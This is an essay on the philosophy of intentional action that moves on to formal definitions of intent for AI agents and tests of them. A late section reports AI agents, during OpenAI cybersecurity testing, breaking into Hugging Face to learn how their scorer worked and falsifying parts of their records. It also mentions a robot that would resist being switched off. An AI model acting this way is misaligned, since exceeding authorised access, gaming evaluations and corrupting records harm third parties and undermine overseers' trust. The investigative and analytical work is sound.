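In the cases so far, some result didn't match what the agent intended. In another of Davidson's examples, the result does match, but the agent still doesn't act intentionally. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to rid himself of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls.

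The climber had a desire and a belief that would have given him a reason to let go, and they caused his hands to let go, but he never chose to loosen his hold. Philosophers call this a *wayward* or *deviant* causal chain. A theory that defines an intentional action as a movement caused by such a desire and belief implies that he dropped his companion intentionally.

In the climber's case, the causal chain goes wrong before his hands move, but a chain can also go wrong after the movement. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, and his shot caused the death he wanted, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

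One proposed repair requires the agent's forming of an intention to be the immediate cause of what he does. This excludes the climber, who never formed an intention to let go. But we can change the example so that he does form one. Mele imagines a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract someone. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks it over. The requirement excludes this case too, because his nervousness comes between the intention and the movement. But nerve signals also come between an intention and an ordinary movement, so we need to know which intermediate steps are allowed.

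Other philosophers require the movement to be sensitive to what the agent wants and to the situation. If the rope had been stickier, a climber who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hands wider, but the nervous climber's hands would have trembled in the same way. But some ordinary actions aren't very sensitive either. Scott Sehon describes a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and succeeds, though he might have moved it at the same speed if he had been trying for 69 or 71. Erasmus Mayr describes a man who can wiggle his ears but can't control how much they wiggle. Both men seem to act intentionally.

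Frankfurt's own solution is *guidance*, which depends on what happens while the agent is acting rather than on what came before. When a person reaches for a cup, something in her would correct her hand if it drifted, but nothing is guiding the climber's hands in this way. This works well for movements that last long enough to correct, but is less convincing for a flick of the finger or the strike of a frog's tongue, which is over almost as soon as it starts.

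Requiring the agent to guide his hand doesn't rule out the pig case, since the gunman guided his shot normally. For such cases, Mele and Moser require the result to come about roughly as the agent planned. The gunman planned to kill his enemy with a bullet, so the pig case doesn't meet this requirement. But no plan specifies every detail, and small departures don't matter. If the bullet had glanced off a button before entering the enemy's chest, most people would still say that the gunman killed him intentionally.

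It can also be hard to tell whether a plan has been followed. In one of Mele and Moser's cases, Ann gives out admission slips at a concert hall, blue ones to men from her left pocket and red ones to women from her right. She wears gloves and doesn't look at the slips. By accident, her left pocket contains a piece of white litmus paper that turns blue when a bare hand touches it. She gives it to Harry and it turns blue in his hand, so he has a blue slip. Ann did everything she planned to do, but Mele and Moser exclude her success because it came about very differently from how her evidence indicated it would.

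None of these proposals has won general agreement. Davidson hoped in an early essay to state sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he later concluded that we can't analyse the freedom to act without using the notion of intention. Kelley thinks the climber has a small degree of control over dropping his companion, because he would also have lost his nerve and dropped him in slightly different circumstances. But she thinks this is not the kind of control that intentional action requires.

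### Whether he could do it again

When someone's success looks lucky, we often ask whether she could do it again. Shepherd's account of control makes this question precise by measuring how often the agent succeeds at a goal across well-chosen circumstances. This success rate is like the reliability of a movement, except that the plan is held fixed while the movement varies.

The measure of control depends on how we describe the goal. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws a hundred darts at the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, and his darts land within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.82 for coming within five inches.

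Shepherd gives the example of Frankie, a novice baseball player who usually strikes out and has never hit a home run. Frankie has just seen a film that convinced him he only needs to believe in himself. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard, and sends the ball just over the fence. The result is what he intended, and his intention caused it.

We measure the batter's control by keeping his intention the same and changing other things slightly. The ball might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or his muscles might be a little more tired. If he hits a home run in 3 out of 1,000 such variations, his control over hitting a home run is 0.003, so the home run was luck. He still swung intentionally, since his control over swinging the bat hard may be close to 1.

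This verdict depends on the variations we choose. If we considered only cases with exactly the same pitch and swing, Frankie would succeed every time. Shepherd therefore requires a large set of cases, with explicit decisions about what varies. To judge a single event, he says, we must start from the actual circumstances and include all their causally relevant features. In his example, Tormund is anxious but well rested. Tormund does badly in most situations where he is anxious and well in most where he is rested, so we must look at situations where he is both.

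Shepherd then uses these variations to define non-deviant causation. The agent's plan must be among the causes of what she does. Her behaviour must match the plan as closely as is normal for her in such circumstances. And the causal route must lead to that degree of match often enough when it is taken. The gunman fails the last condition, since shots that miss by a mile very rarely stampede pigs onto the intended victim.

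Tasks at which even experts usually fail raise a difficulty. Over their careers, the greatest home-run hitters have hit fewer than one home run per ten official at-bats. If hitting a home run intentionally required success half the time, nobody would ever have done it. Shepherd discusses an agent who succeeds only 4 per cent of the time, by the same causal route as when she fails. He says her successes are partly lucky but not deviant. We could then say that an expert hits a home run intentionally and Frankie does not because the expert has much more control. But Shepherd requires only a "sufficient" degree of control for intentional action, and he doesn't specify how much is sufficient for a given task.

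Kelley allows the standard of control required for action to change with the context. Suppose an unskilled player aims at the bullseye and hits it. He can't do this reliably, but where his throw lands depends slightly on his aim, since he would have hit the ground if he had aimed there. She concludes that hitting the bullseye counts as his action in contexts where we set a low standard of control.

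The opposite difficulty is that an agent may succeed reliably without seeming to control anything. In a case that Mele and Moser credit to Michael Costa, Mike throws two fair dice and wins $20 if he gets anything but a double six. He gets a seven. Mele and Moser say that he did not intentionally avoid the double six, because he had no control over how the dice landed. Shepherd disagrees. He compares Mike to a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws and sometimes misses through no fault of his own. (Shepherd also puts Mike's chance of success at 92 per cent, but it is 35/36, or about 97 per cent.) Shepherd argues that once the player has done everything he can, his success, like Mike's, depends only on a reliable process.

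Shepherd has a point, since nobody controls every step between a decision and its result. But the basketball player raised his rate of success by practising, while Mike would do just as well on his first throw as on his thousandth. If we say both have control, we still need another word for what the player has and Mike lacks.

Reliability also raises a question about the climber. Suppose he is so nervous that intending to let go always makes his hands tremble and open. If his plan is simply to let go, he succeeds every time, and by the same route. Shepherd considers a similar case, in which an angel balanced on the head of a pin intends to fall and will fall whichever way it moves. He accepts that its fall is not deviant. This is tolerable for the angel, because it is hard to say what else falling on purpose would involve, but it seems wrong for the climber, whose hands open because he is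 frightened of what he intends. A stricter plan, such as letting go by relaxing his grip, would exclude the trembling, but then whether his letting go counts as deviant depends largely on how much detail we include in the plan.

### Two video games at once

The cases of luck show that someone can intend a result and bring it about without doing so intentionally. A separate dispute is whether someone can do a thing intentionally without having intended *that* thing. According to the *Simple View*, she can't.

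Michael Bratman argued against it in 1984. He imagined an ambidextrous man playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he tries to guide a missile into a target. The two games are linked, so that he can hit either target but can't hit both. If he is about to hit both at once, both games shut down. The man knows this. But each target is hard to hit, so he thinks he has a better chance of hitting one of them if he tries for both. He hits the first target, in just the way he was trying to. Bratman's argument runs as follows:

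1. The man hits the first target intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit the first target.
3. He was trying for the second target in the same way, so he intended to hit that one too.
4. He knew he couldn't hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows one can't do together.
5. But he wasn't irrational, because playing both games was a sensible way to hit a target.
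6. So the Simple View is false.

Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, as long as it is suitably related to something she does intend. The man may have intended only to hit one or the other of the two targets.

Hugh McCann defended the Simple View by rejecting the fourth step. He held that the man intends to hit each target, and that it can be rational to have intentions that can't all succeed. The man is somewhat like a woman who applies for two full-time jobs and does her best to get each, knowing that she can't take both. Bratman can reply that intentions help us plan, so if she intended to take both jobs, she ought to be looking for homes in two cities, which would be absurd. It seems more natural to say that she intends to apply for both and take one. Another defence of the Simple View is that the man has conditional intentions, to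 hit each target unless he hits the other. This makes his intentions consistent, but more complicated than we would otherwise have thought.

Mele offers a simpler case against the Simple View. Alice is mowing her lawn, and each step seems intentional, but she need not have a separate intention to take each one. Santiago Amaya replies that such steps are *non-intentional*. Alice doesn't care whether she crosses the lawn in forty steps or forty-one, so leaving one out wouldn't be a mistake. This is plausible for the steps, but it doesn't explain the video game case, since the man cared about hitting the first target.

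Shepherd sides with Bratman and gives his own example. Dan is a sprinter who intends only to run fast and doesn't know his times. He runs 100 metres in 9.92 seconds, as he reliably can. Shepherd thinks Dan intentionally runs it in under ten seconds. Others may prefer to say that Dan intentionally runs fast, and that his time is in fact under ten seconds. Kelley would presumably agree with them, since she holds that people can't do something intentionally if they have no idea they are doing it.

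### The chairman and the environment

Philosophers usually test such claims against their own sense of what sounds right. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, surveyed 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

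The chairman has the same goal in both stories and is equally indifferent to the side effect he foresees. Yet 82 per cent of readers of the first story said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of readers of the second said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference with a story about a lieutenant who sends his squad to the top of a hill, which takes the soldiers into the line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.

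Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Many Labs 2* (2018), an attempt by laboratories in many countries to replicate 28 findings in psychology, gave the chairman story to nearly 8,000 people. They rated how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale, and the average was about 5.3 for the harm and 2.2 for the help. But Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) tested people from eight cultures and found that the difference was often weaker. In two traditional rural communities, in Samoa and Vanuatu, people were more likely to say that the good side effect was intentional than the bad one.

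Knobe's own explanation is that moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action. In later work with Dean Pettit, he suggested that people compare the agent's attitude with the one he ought to have. The chairman ought to oppose harming the environment and favour helping it, so his indifference makes him more willing to harm it, and less willing to help it, than he should be.

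If this is right, the accounts of Davidson, Mele and Moser, and Shepherd are incomplete. They define intentional action by what the agent wanted and planned and how the action came about, and these are the same in both stories.

Others think moral judgement distorts people's answers. On this view, people who read the first story want to blame the chairman, and saying he did it intentionally is a way of doing so. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people avoid saying he didn't harm the environment intentionally, even if they think it is strictly true, because in conversation this would imply that he wasn't to blame.

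Another of Knobe's experiments makes it harder to attribute everything to blame. A man in Nazi Germany wants to make money and doesn't care whether his plan breaks a racial law or complies with it. When the plan broke the law, 81 per cent of participants said that he broke it intentionally, though most people today would not blame him for doing so. Only 30 per cent said that he fulfilled the law intentionally when the plan complied with it. The difference seems to come from his breaking a rule, even though the rule was terrible.

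Edouard Machery proposed an explanation that doesn't involve morality. In his story, Joe wants the largest smoothie in the shop. If the cashier tells him that it now costs a dollar more and he buys it anyway, 95 per cent of people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If she tells him that it comes in a free commemorative cup, and he says he doesn't care about the cup, only 45 per cent say he got the cup intentionally. Machery suggests that people think an agent intentionally accepts a drawback to get a benefit. This fits Joe, who would presumably rather keep his dollar. It fits the chairman less well, because he says he doesn't care about the environment, so harming it isn't a drawback from his point of view.

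People also seem to distinguish between doing something intentionally and intending to do it. They are much less willing to say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment than that he harmed it intentionally. This supports Bratman against the Simple View, at least as an account of how people talk. Two juries could therefore agree on everything the chairman knew and wanted and still give different answers if a judge asked one whether he harmed the environment intentionally and the other whether he intended to harm it.

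## How to tell what an artificial agent intended

A jury can ask the chairman what he knew and wanted, and judge his answers by its experience of other people. Neither method helps much with a trading program or a delivery robot. Even if we grant that such a system has goals, its movements have many results, and we need a way to tell which ones it intended. Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate what an agent intended from its beliefs, its values and the other actions available to it.

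### Whether it would have acted anyway

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the causal models that Halpern uses to define actual causes. They add the probability that the agent assigns to each way things might be, and a number, called a *utility*, for how much the agent values each complete outcome. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

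On their account, an agent performs an action intentionally if it had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to be better. This excludes an epileptic's seizure. They also say that Davidson's nervous climber didn't let go intentionally, because by the time his hands loosened he had no other choice. That is the right answer, but the model doesn't determine when nervousness takes away a choice, so whoever builds the model has to decide that first.

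One test of whether an agent intended a result is whether it would still have acted if the action had made no difference to that result. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 units to Louis, while Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it made no difference to whether Sibella died, so he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

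Now suppose that each death is worth 50 units to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple test then implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a set of results such that, if all of them were guaranteed, some alternative would be at least as good as what the agent did. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets this condition. Here the minimal set contains both deaths, so Louis intends both.

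What an agent counts as intending also depends on which alternatives we consider. A man can choose between two jobs that each pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him. The first would also impress his girlfriend (worth 3), and the second would also please his parents (worth 2). Having to work subtracts 1 in either case. He takes the first job, for a total value of 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with taking the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money either way. This seems right, because asking why he took a job is different from asking why he took *that* job.

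Another example is more troubling. Studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but brings good grades, worth 10 to her, and the grades bring a job, worth another 10. She would stop studying if the grades were guaranteed, because the job would follow, but she would still study for the grades if only the job were guaranteed. The minimal set therefore contains only the grades, so by this definition she doesn't intend to get the job, although she values it as much as the grades. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her, which separates the grades as a means from the feeling as an end. She then intends to get both the grades and the job. But a modeller who didn't already know the right answer would have had no particular reason to add it.

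### What a court would want from a definition

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, approaches the problem from the law and lists ten things an agent needs before anyone can sensibly ask what it intended. The agent must have actions to choose from and partly know the state of its world. There must be workable notions of probability and causation, so that the agent can predict results with its own causal model. It must also have plans and prefer at least one state of the world to others. Early in training, many learning programs act at random to find out what their actions do. A program doing this has no plan in this sense, and Ashton finds it difficult to say that it intends the results.

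Ashton also requires a second causal model, one that other people accept as accurate. A court needs both models to separate intention from recklessness. A driver who thinks he can take a bend at 90 miles an hour doesn't intend to crash, but the accepted model shows how large a risk he took.

A good definition of intention should meet twelve conditions, including the following three. Intention should not depend on success, so a bomber whose bomb fails to go off has the same intention as one whose bomb explodes. An agent can intend an unlikely result; otherwise, someone who attempted a difficult murder could deny intending it because it was unlikely to succeed. An agent who intends an end also intends the means necessary to it.

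The law also recognises *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow. In a standard example, which Ashton adapts in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), a man puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Because the bomb may not go off, the passengers' deaths aren't almost certain when he plants it. Ashton still counts the deaths as obliquely intended, because they are almost certain if the plane blows up as the man intends. He argues that a narrow definition would let unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended side effects.

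Ashton's own definition of direct intent is less successful. An agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at the result. The aim can be implicit, and an agent has an implicit aim if some other action would have been less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this clause as a description of what courts do, since they can't observe what the accused was thinking. If someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head when he could have put it down, a court will infer that he meant to do harm.

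This definition wrongly implies that a self-driving car directly intends to collide whenever it sets out, because it foresees a small chance of a collision and could make one less likely by staying in the garage. Ashton himself worries that a vehicle that planned its trips by such a rule might never leave the garage. The presence of a safer alternative is some evidence of what an agent intended, but it can't be part of what it means to intend the harm.

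### The reason for choosing one policy over another

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and try to meet all of Ashton's conditions except the one about oblique intent. They start from a fault in the earlier definition. In the bomb example, it identifies which *variables* an agent means to affect, but not which way the agent wants them to go. A surgeon operates to affect whether a patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. To handle such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible.

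Ward and colleagues object to the earlier definition with the example of a program that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app still running, which gives the program its highest utility. The definition implies that the program intends only this outcome, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching for which it chose the videos.

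Their own definition concerns a *policy*, a rule that tells the agent what to do given what it observes. We apply it as follows:

1. Write down the agent's own causal model, in which some variables stand for its decision, some for what may follow, and some for what it values. A *setting* fixes all the background facts that the agent doesn't control, and the model gives each setting a probability.
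2. Take the policy *π* that the agent follows, and a set of reference policies that it could have followed instead.
3. Choose a set of results *Y*, and for each result a list of settings in which to guarantee it. Call these lists *W*.
4. Pick a reference policy *π′*. Work out its expected utility (EU) if the results in *Y* were guaranteed, in the settings in *W*, to turn out as they would have under *π*.
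5. Check whether *π′* would then be at least as good as *π*:

EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π′* with *Y* fixed in *W*)

If the inequality holds, and would fail if we dropped any result or setting, then the agent *intentionally causes* the results in *Y* in the settings listed for them. These results are its reason for choosing *π* over *π′*.

### A robot on the doorstep

Suppose a delivery robot can press a doorbell or leave it alone. If it presses, the bell rings, the householder opens the door, and the baby wakes. The robot values an open door at 10, pressing the button at −1, and waking the baby at −2. Pressing is worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and leaving the button alone is worth 0. We can then suppose that one result at a time is guaranteed to happen even if the robot doesn't press, and work out what leaving the button alone would be worth.

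| Result guaranteed | Value of leaving the button alone | As good as pressing (7)? | What the result was |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | |
| The door opens | 10 | Yes | The end |
| The bell rings | 10 − 2 = 8 | Yes | A means |
| The baby wakes | −2 | No | A side effect |

The robot intends to get the door open and to ring the bell, but it doesn't intend to wake the baby. Adding the baby's waking to one of the other results doesn't change this, because the larger set would no longer be minimal. The condition doesn't distinguish the end from the means, since the robot intends both. To distinguish them, we can suppose that the door were sure to stay shut however long the bell rang. Pressing would then be worth −3, and the robot would have no reason to want the bell to ring.

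A restriction can show up as an intended result. Suppose that waking the baby subtracts 6 from the value of an outcome, and that the robot can also send the householder a message. Sending the message subtracts 1, wakes nobody, and gets the door opened three times in five. That chance of getting the door opened is worth 6, so sending the message is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Pressing the bell is now worth only 3, so the robot sends the message. If the baby were sure to sleep through the bell, pressing it would be worth 9. The robot therefore intends to keep the baby asleep when sending the message is compared with pressing the bell, and to get the door open when it is compared with doing nothing.

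### Intended results as causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes a result, its decision is an actual cause of that result in the agent's own model. In every setting on a minimal list, the result would have been different if the agent had followed the alternative policy. If the result would have been the same in some setting, guaranteeing it there would change nothing, so that setting could be dropped and the list wouldn't be minimal.

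It follows that an agent can't intentionally cause something that it believes it can't influence. If the visitor at the door has never thought about the neighbour, then in her model pressing the button doesn't affect whether he wakes, so she woke him unintentionally. The same reasoning applies to Roderick Chisholm's example of a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The man gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so running over the pedestrian doesn't affect the uncle.

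The proof also shows that an intended result has to pass the but-for test, though the theorem doesn't state this. This is a problem because Caesar's death fails the test when Cassius is waiting behind him to strike if Brutus doesn't. Suppose Brutus knows about Cassius and thinks there is an even chance that he will lose his nerve. Caesar's death is worth 10 to Brutus and the effort of thrusting takes 1 away from that, so thrusting is worth 9 and holding still is worth 5. To make holding still at least as good as thrusting, we need to guarantee the death only in the setting where Cassius loses his nerve. If Cassius would in fact have struck, the definition implies that Brutus did not intentionally cause Caesar's death, even though Brutus stabbed Caesar through the heart in order to kill him.

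Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't have this consequence, because it doesn't divide an intention by setting. Brutus meant to affect whether Caesar died, and death was the outcome he preferred. It may be best to use the later definition to find out why an agent thought its policy worth following, and to determine separately whether the agent brought about the result.

Ward and colleagues also show that an agent can intend a result only if the result lies on a causal path from its decision to something it values. Designers can check for such a path on a diagram before they have any numbers. For example, a robot that values fetching coffee may intend to prevent people from switching it off, because it has to stay on to get the coffee. But such a path isn't enough to establish intent. The baby's waking lowers the delivery robot's score by 2, so it lies on such a path, but the robot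 doesn't intend it.

### Changing the world and watching

So far we have assumed that we know what the agent believes and values, but engineers usually can't determine either by inspecting a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a second test that needs only behaviour. We guarantee a result in the agent's surroundings and see whether the agent changes its policy. If the delivery robot no longer presses the bell when the door is already open, that is evidence that it pressed the bell to get the door open.

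They prove that this test agrees with the first definition under two assumptions. The system must choose a best policy after every change we might make to its surroundings, and it must prefer its usual policy to the alternative only when this gains it something. Real systems meet these assumptions roughly at best. The test also applies to anything that adapts. A thermostat, for example, passes the test for intending a room to be warm, because it stops heating the room if we keep it warm by other means. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent.

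Ward and colleagues first applied the test to findings that other researchers had published in 2022 on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left-hand end of a level and has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing that the agent would get the coin did not change its policy, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. The full test requires checking every minimal set of results that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice.

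They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times. They changed a sentence in the prompt and compared the answers. They printed only one example exchange for each condition and gave no rates, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 would answer the same way.

In one demonstration, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. It told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek medical help.

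In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When they also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and turned to bananas once the user had said it. So the test identifies intended means as well as intended ends.

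### What behaviour leaves open

Their last demonstration went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, much as Chisholm's driver didn't recognise his uncle. If so, it didn't intend to teach the user. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to.

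On either explanation, the change guaranteed a result but also altered what the system believed or valued. This is hard to avoid with language models. A researcher can move a coin without telling the agent anything else, but a prompt is a language model's surroundings, information and instructions all at once. As a control, the user could name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, we would know that the name caused the refusal, but not which explanation was correct.

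Even a clean test rarely narrows an agent's possible goals to one, and the tester has to think of the alternatives that remain. While the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the first CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both getting the coin and reaching the end. Moving the coin ruled out the coin as the goal, but the agent might have been trying to reach the end wall or just to keep moving right, and telling these apart would take a level with a different layout. Similarly, GPT-4's advice about the ambulance fits both a concern for the patient's survival and a policy of recommending professional help whenever a user hasn't yet called for it.

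Asking the system for its reasons does not replace this work, because a system could write a plausible plan that had no influence on what it did next. In the "monkey" demonstration, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning on request and named the intermediate step that its behaviour also suggested, but the written reasoning was one more output of the system. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson's Larry, who wants both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, might sincerely but mistakenly say that he went to the barber's for the haircut. A stated reason is most useful for suggesting which result to guarantee. If Larry would still go to the barber's after someone else had cut his hair, the haircut was not his only reason for going.

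### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

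Part of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had AI systems label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or credentials in general | 66 |
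| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to settle the matter. When the AI systems had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent, but METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents' actions are better evidence of what they intended. More than two days before the main attack, some of them had worked out how to produce the answers and told the others. If answers were all they wanted, they could have stopped there. They went on because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. This comes close to the test Ward and colleagues propose, with the answers as the guaranteed result, although nobody had set it up as an experiment.

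The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't included any such check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed. An observer who modelled the situation accurately would find the attack pointless. It makes sense only given the agents' belief that knowing more about the scorer would help them pass.

It is harder to say whose success the agents were after. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, and wrote that they were doing it to help their peers. The risk they took is better evidence of that aim than their words alone. But agents were also receiving assignments from one another, and one researcher told METR that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been following what they took to be instructions.

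METR acknowledges that some of this evidence is weak. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. Some records were incomplete, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. OpenAI had also withdrawn the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators couldn't test whether such agents would still attack if told the truth about the scorer.

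The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should establish the conditions of the incident, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they tried to deceive people. It should also establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The August investigation did not cover those last two questions.

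## Whether an artificial system can be an intentional agent

An intentional agent can act for ends of its own, guided by states that represent how things are. On Israel and colleagues' account of accomplishment, which leaves out thought, a system can accomplish many things without being an intentional agent. For example, getting into Hugging Face was an accomplishment of the agents that broke in, whatever they intended. Tests for particular intentions don't show whether a system is an intentional agent either, because using them means assuming it has beliefs and values.

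### What moves in a software agent

A language-model agent has no obvious movable parts, unlike a frog with its tongue or a robot that may have a gripper. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness gives the model a task, reads the model's output, and carries out any commands in it, known as tool calls. It then adds the outcome to the model's next input.

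Suppose the model produces a command to delete a file, and the file disappears. The movement could be the text, the tool call or the change on the disk. Israel placed a frog's movement at the point where the laws of frog psychology stop applying. By that standard the text is the best candidate, because the regularities that training produced in the model end there. When the harness is connected, producing the command amounts to calling the tool, and calling the tool deletes the file. When the harness is disconnected, the same text appears on a screen but the file stays on the disk, just as the bell stays silent when someone has cut the wire.

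We could also treat the model and the harness together as the agent. The tool call is then the movement, and the text is more like a nerve signal. The choice matters when something goes wrong between the two. If a faulty harness garbles a correct command and deletes the wrong file, the combined agent has made a mistake in performance, but the model alone has only faced bad circumstances.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models in purely conversational settings lack a strong distinction between action and communication. If a man says that the ice on a pond is safe but walks round it, his detour helps us judge what he believes. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we have two pieces of text and no obvious reason to trust one more than the other. A software agent gives us more evidence because it also acts. For example, it may write that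 it will leave a file alone and then delete it.

### Beliefs, desires and a first-person view

One case against artificial agents follows from Davidson's theory of action. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. An agent must be able to act intentionally.
2. Acting intentionally requires beliefs and desires that cause the action in the right way.
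3. A state is a belief or a desire only if it is about something in its own right, and not just because people have given it a meaning.
4. The states of present artificial systems are about things only because people have given them a meaning.
5. So present artificial systems are not agents.

On one view, a computer's states are about things only because of how people use them, just as a town map is about a town only because people draw and use it that way. Longin thinks this argument sets too strict a standard for agency, since we may want to count children as agents even when they lack the mental states it requires, and adults do much of what they do automatically.

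The fourth premise is plausible for a program whose author decides what each symbol stands for, but less plausible for newer systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some agents built around language models have an architecture familiar from everyday psychology. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants observe, reflect, and plan each day in detail based on their memories and other relevant beliefs and desires. The sentences in a character's memory affect what the character does next even when no human reads them, whereas a map can't make anyone start walking. This makes the sentences more like beliefs than the map is, but it doesn't show that they are beliefs, and a defender of the premise can still say that they mean something only to a human reader.

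The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker gave a different argument in 1981. According to *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018), she held that forming an intention means endorsing a thought of the form "I shall do A". This requires a first-person perspective, which no description of oneself can replace. Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker argued that machines only apply rules to separate pieces of input, and that no amount of third-person information processed this way compels a shift to first-person knowledge. She concluded that computers can't act, however sophisticated they become.

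Berkich replies that people don't usually need first-person thoughts to act either. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. Davidson's theory requires only a suitable desire and belief. Baker could object that this belief is about oneself, since the caveman must believe that *he* will be safe if he climbs. Berkich distinguishes having a belief about what is in fact oneself from thinking of it as "I". A robot could represent its own position and act on that representation without being able to think of itself as "I".

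The example of Kermit the frog supports this reply, since the state that makes him strike doesn't represent Kermit himself. Baker later allowed for something similar. She described a dog that wants a bone, remembers where it is and digs there, reasoning from its own point of view without any concept of itself. She called this a rudimentary first-person perspective, distinct from the robust perspective of persons, and associated it with minimal agency.

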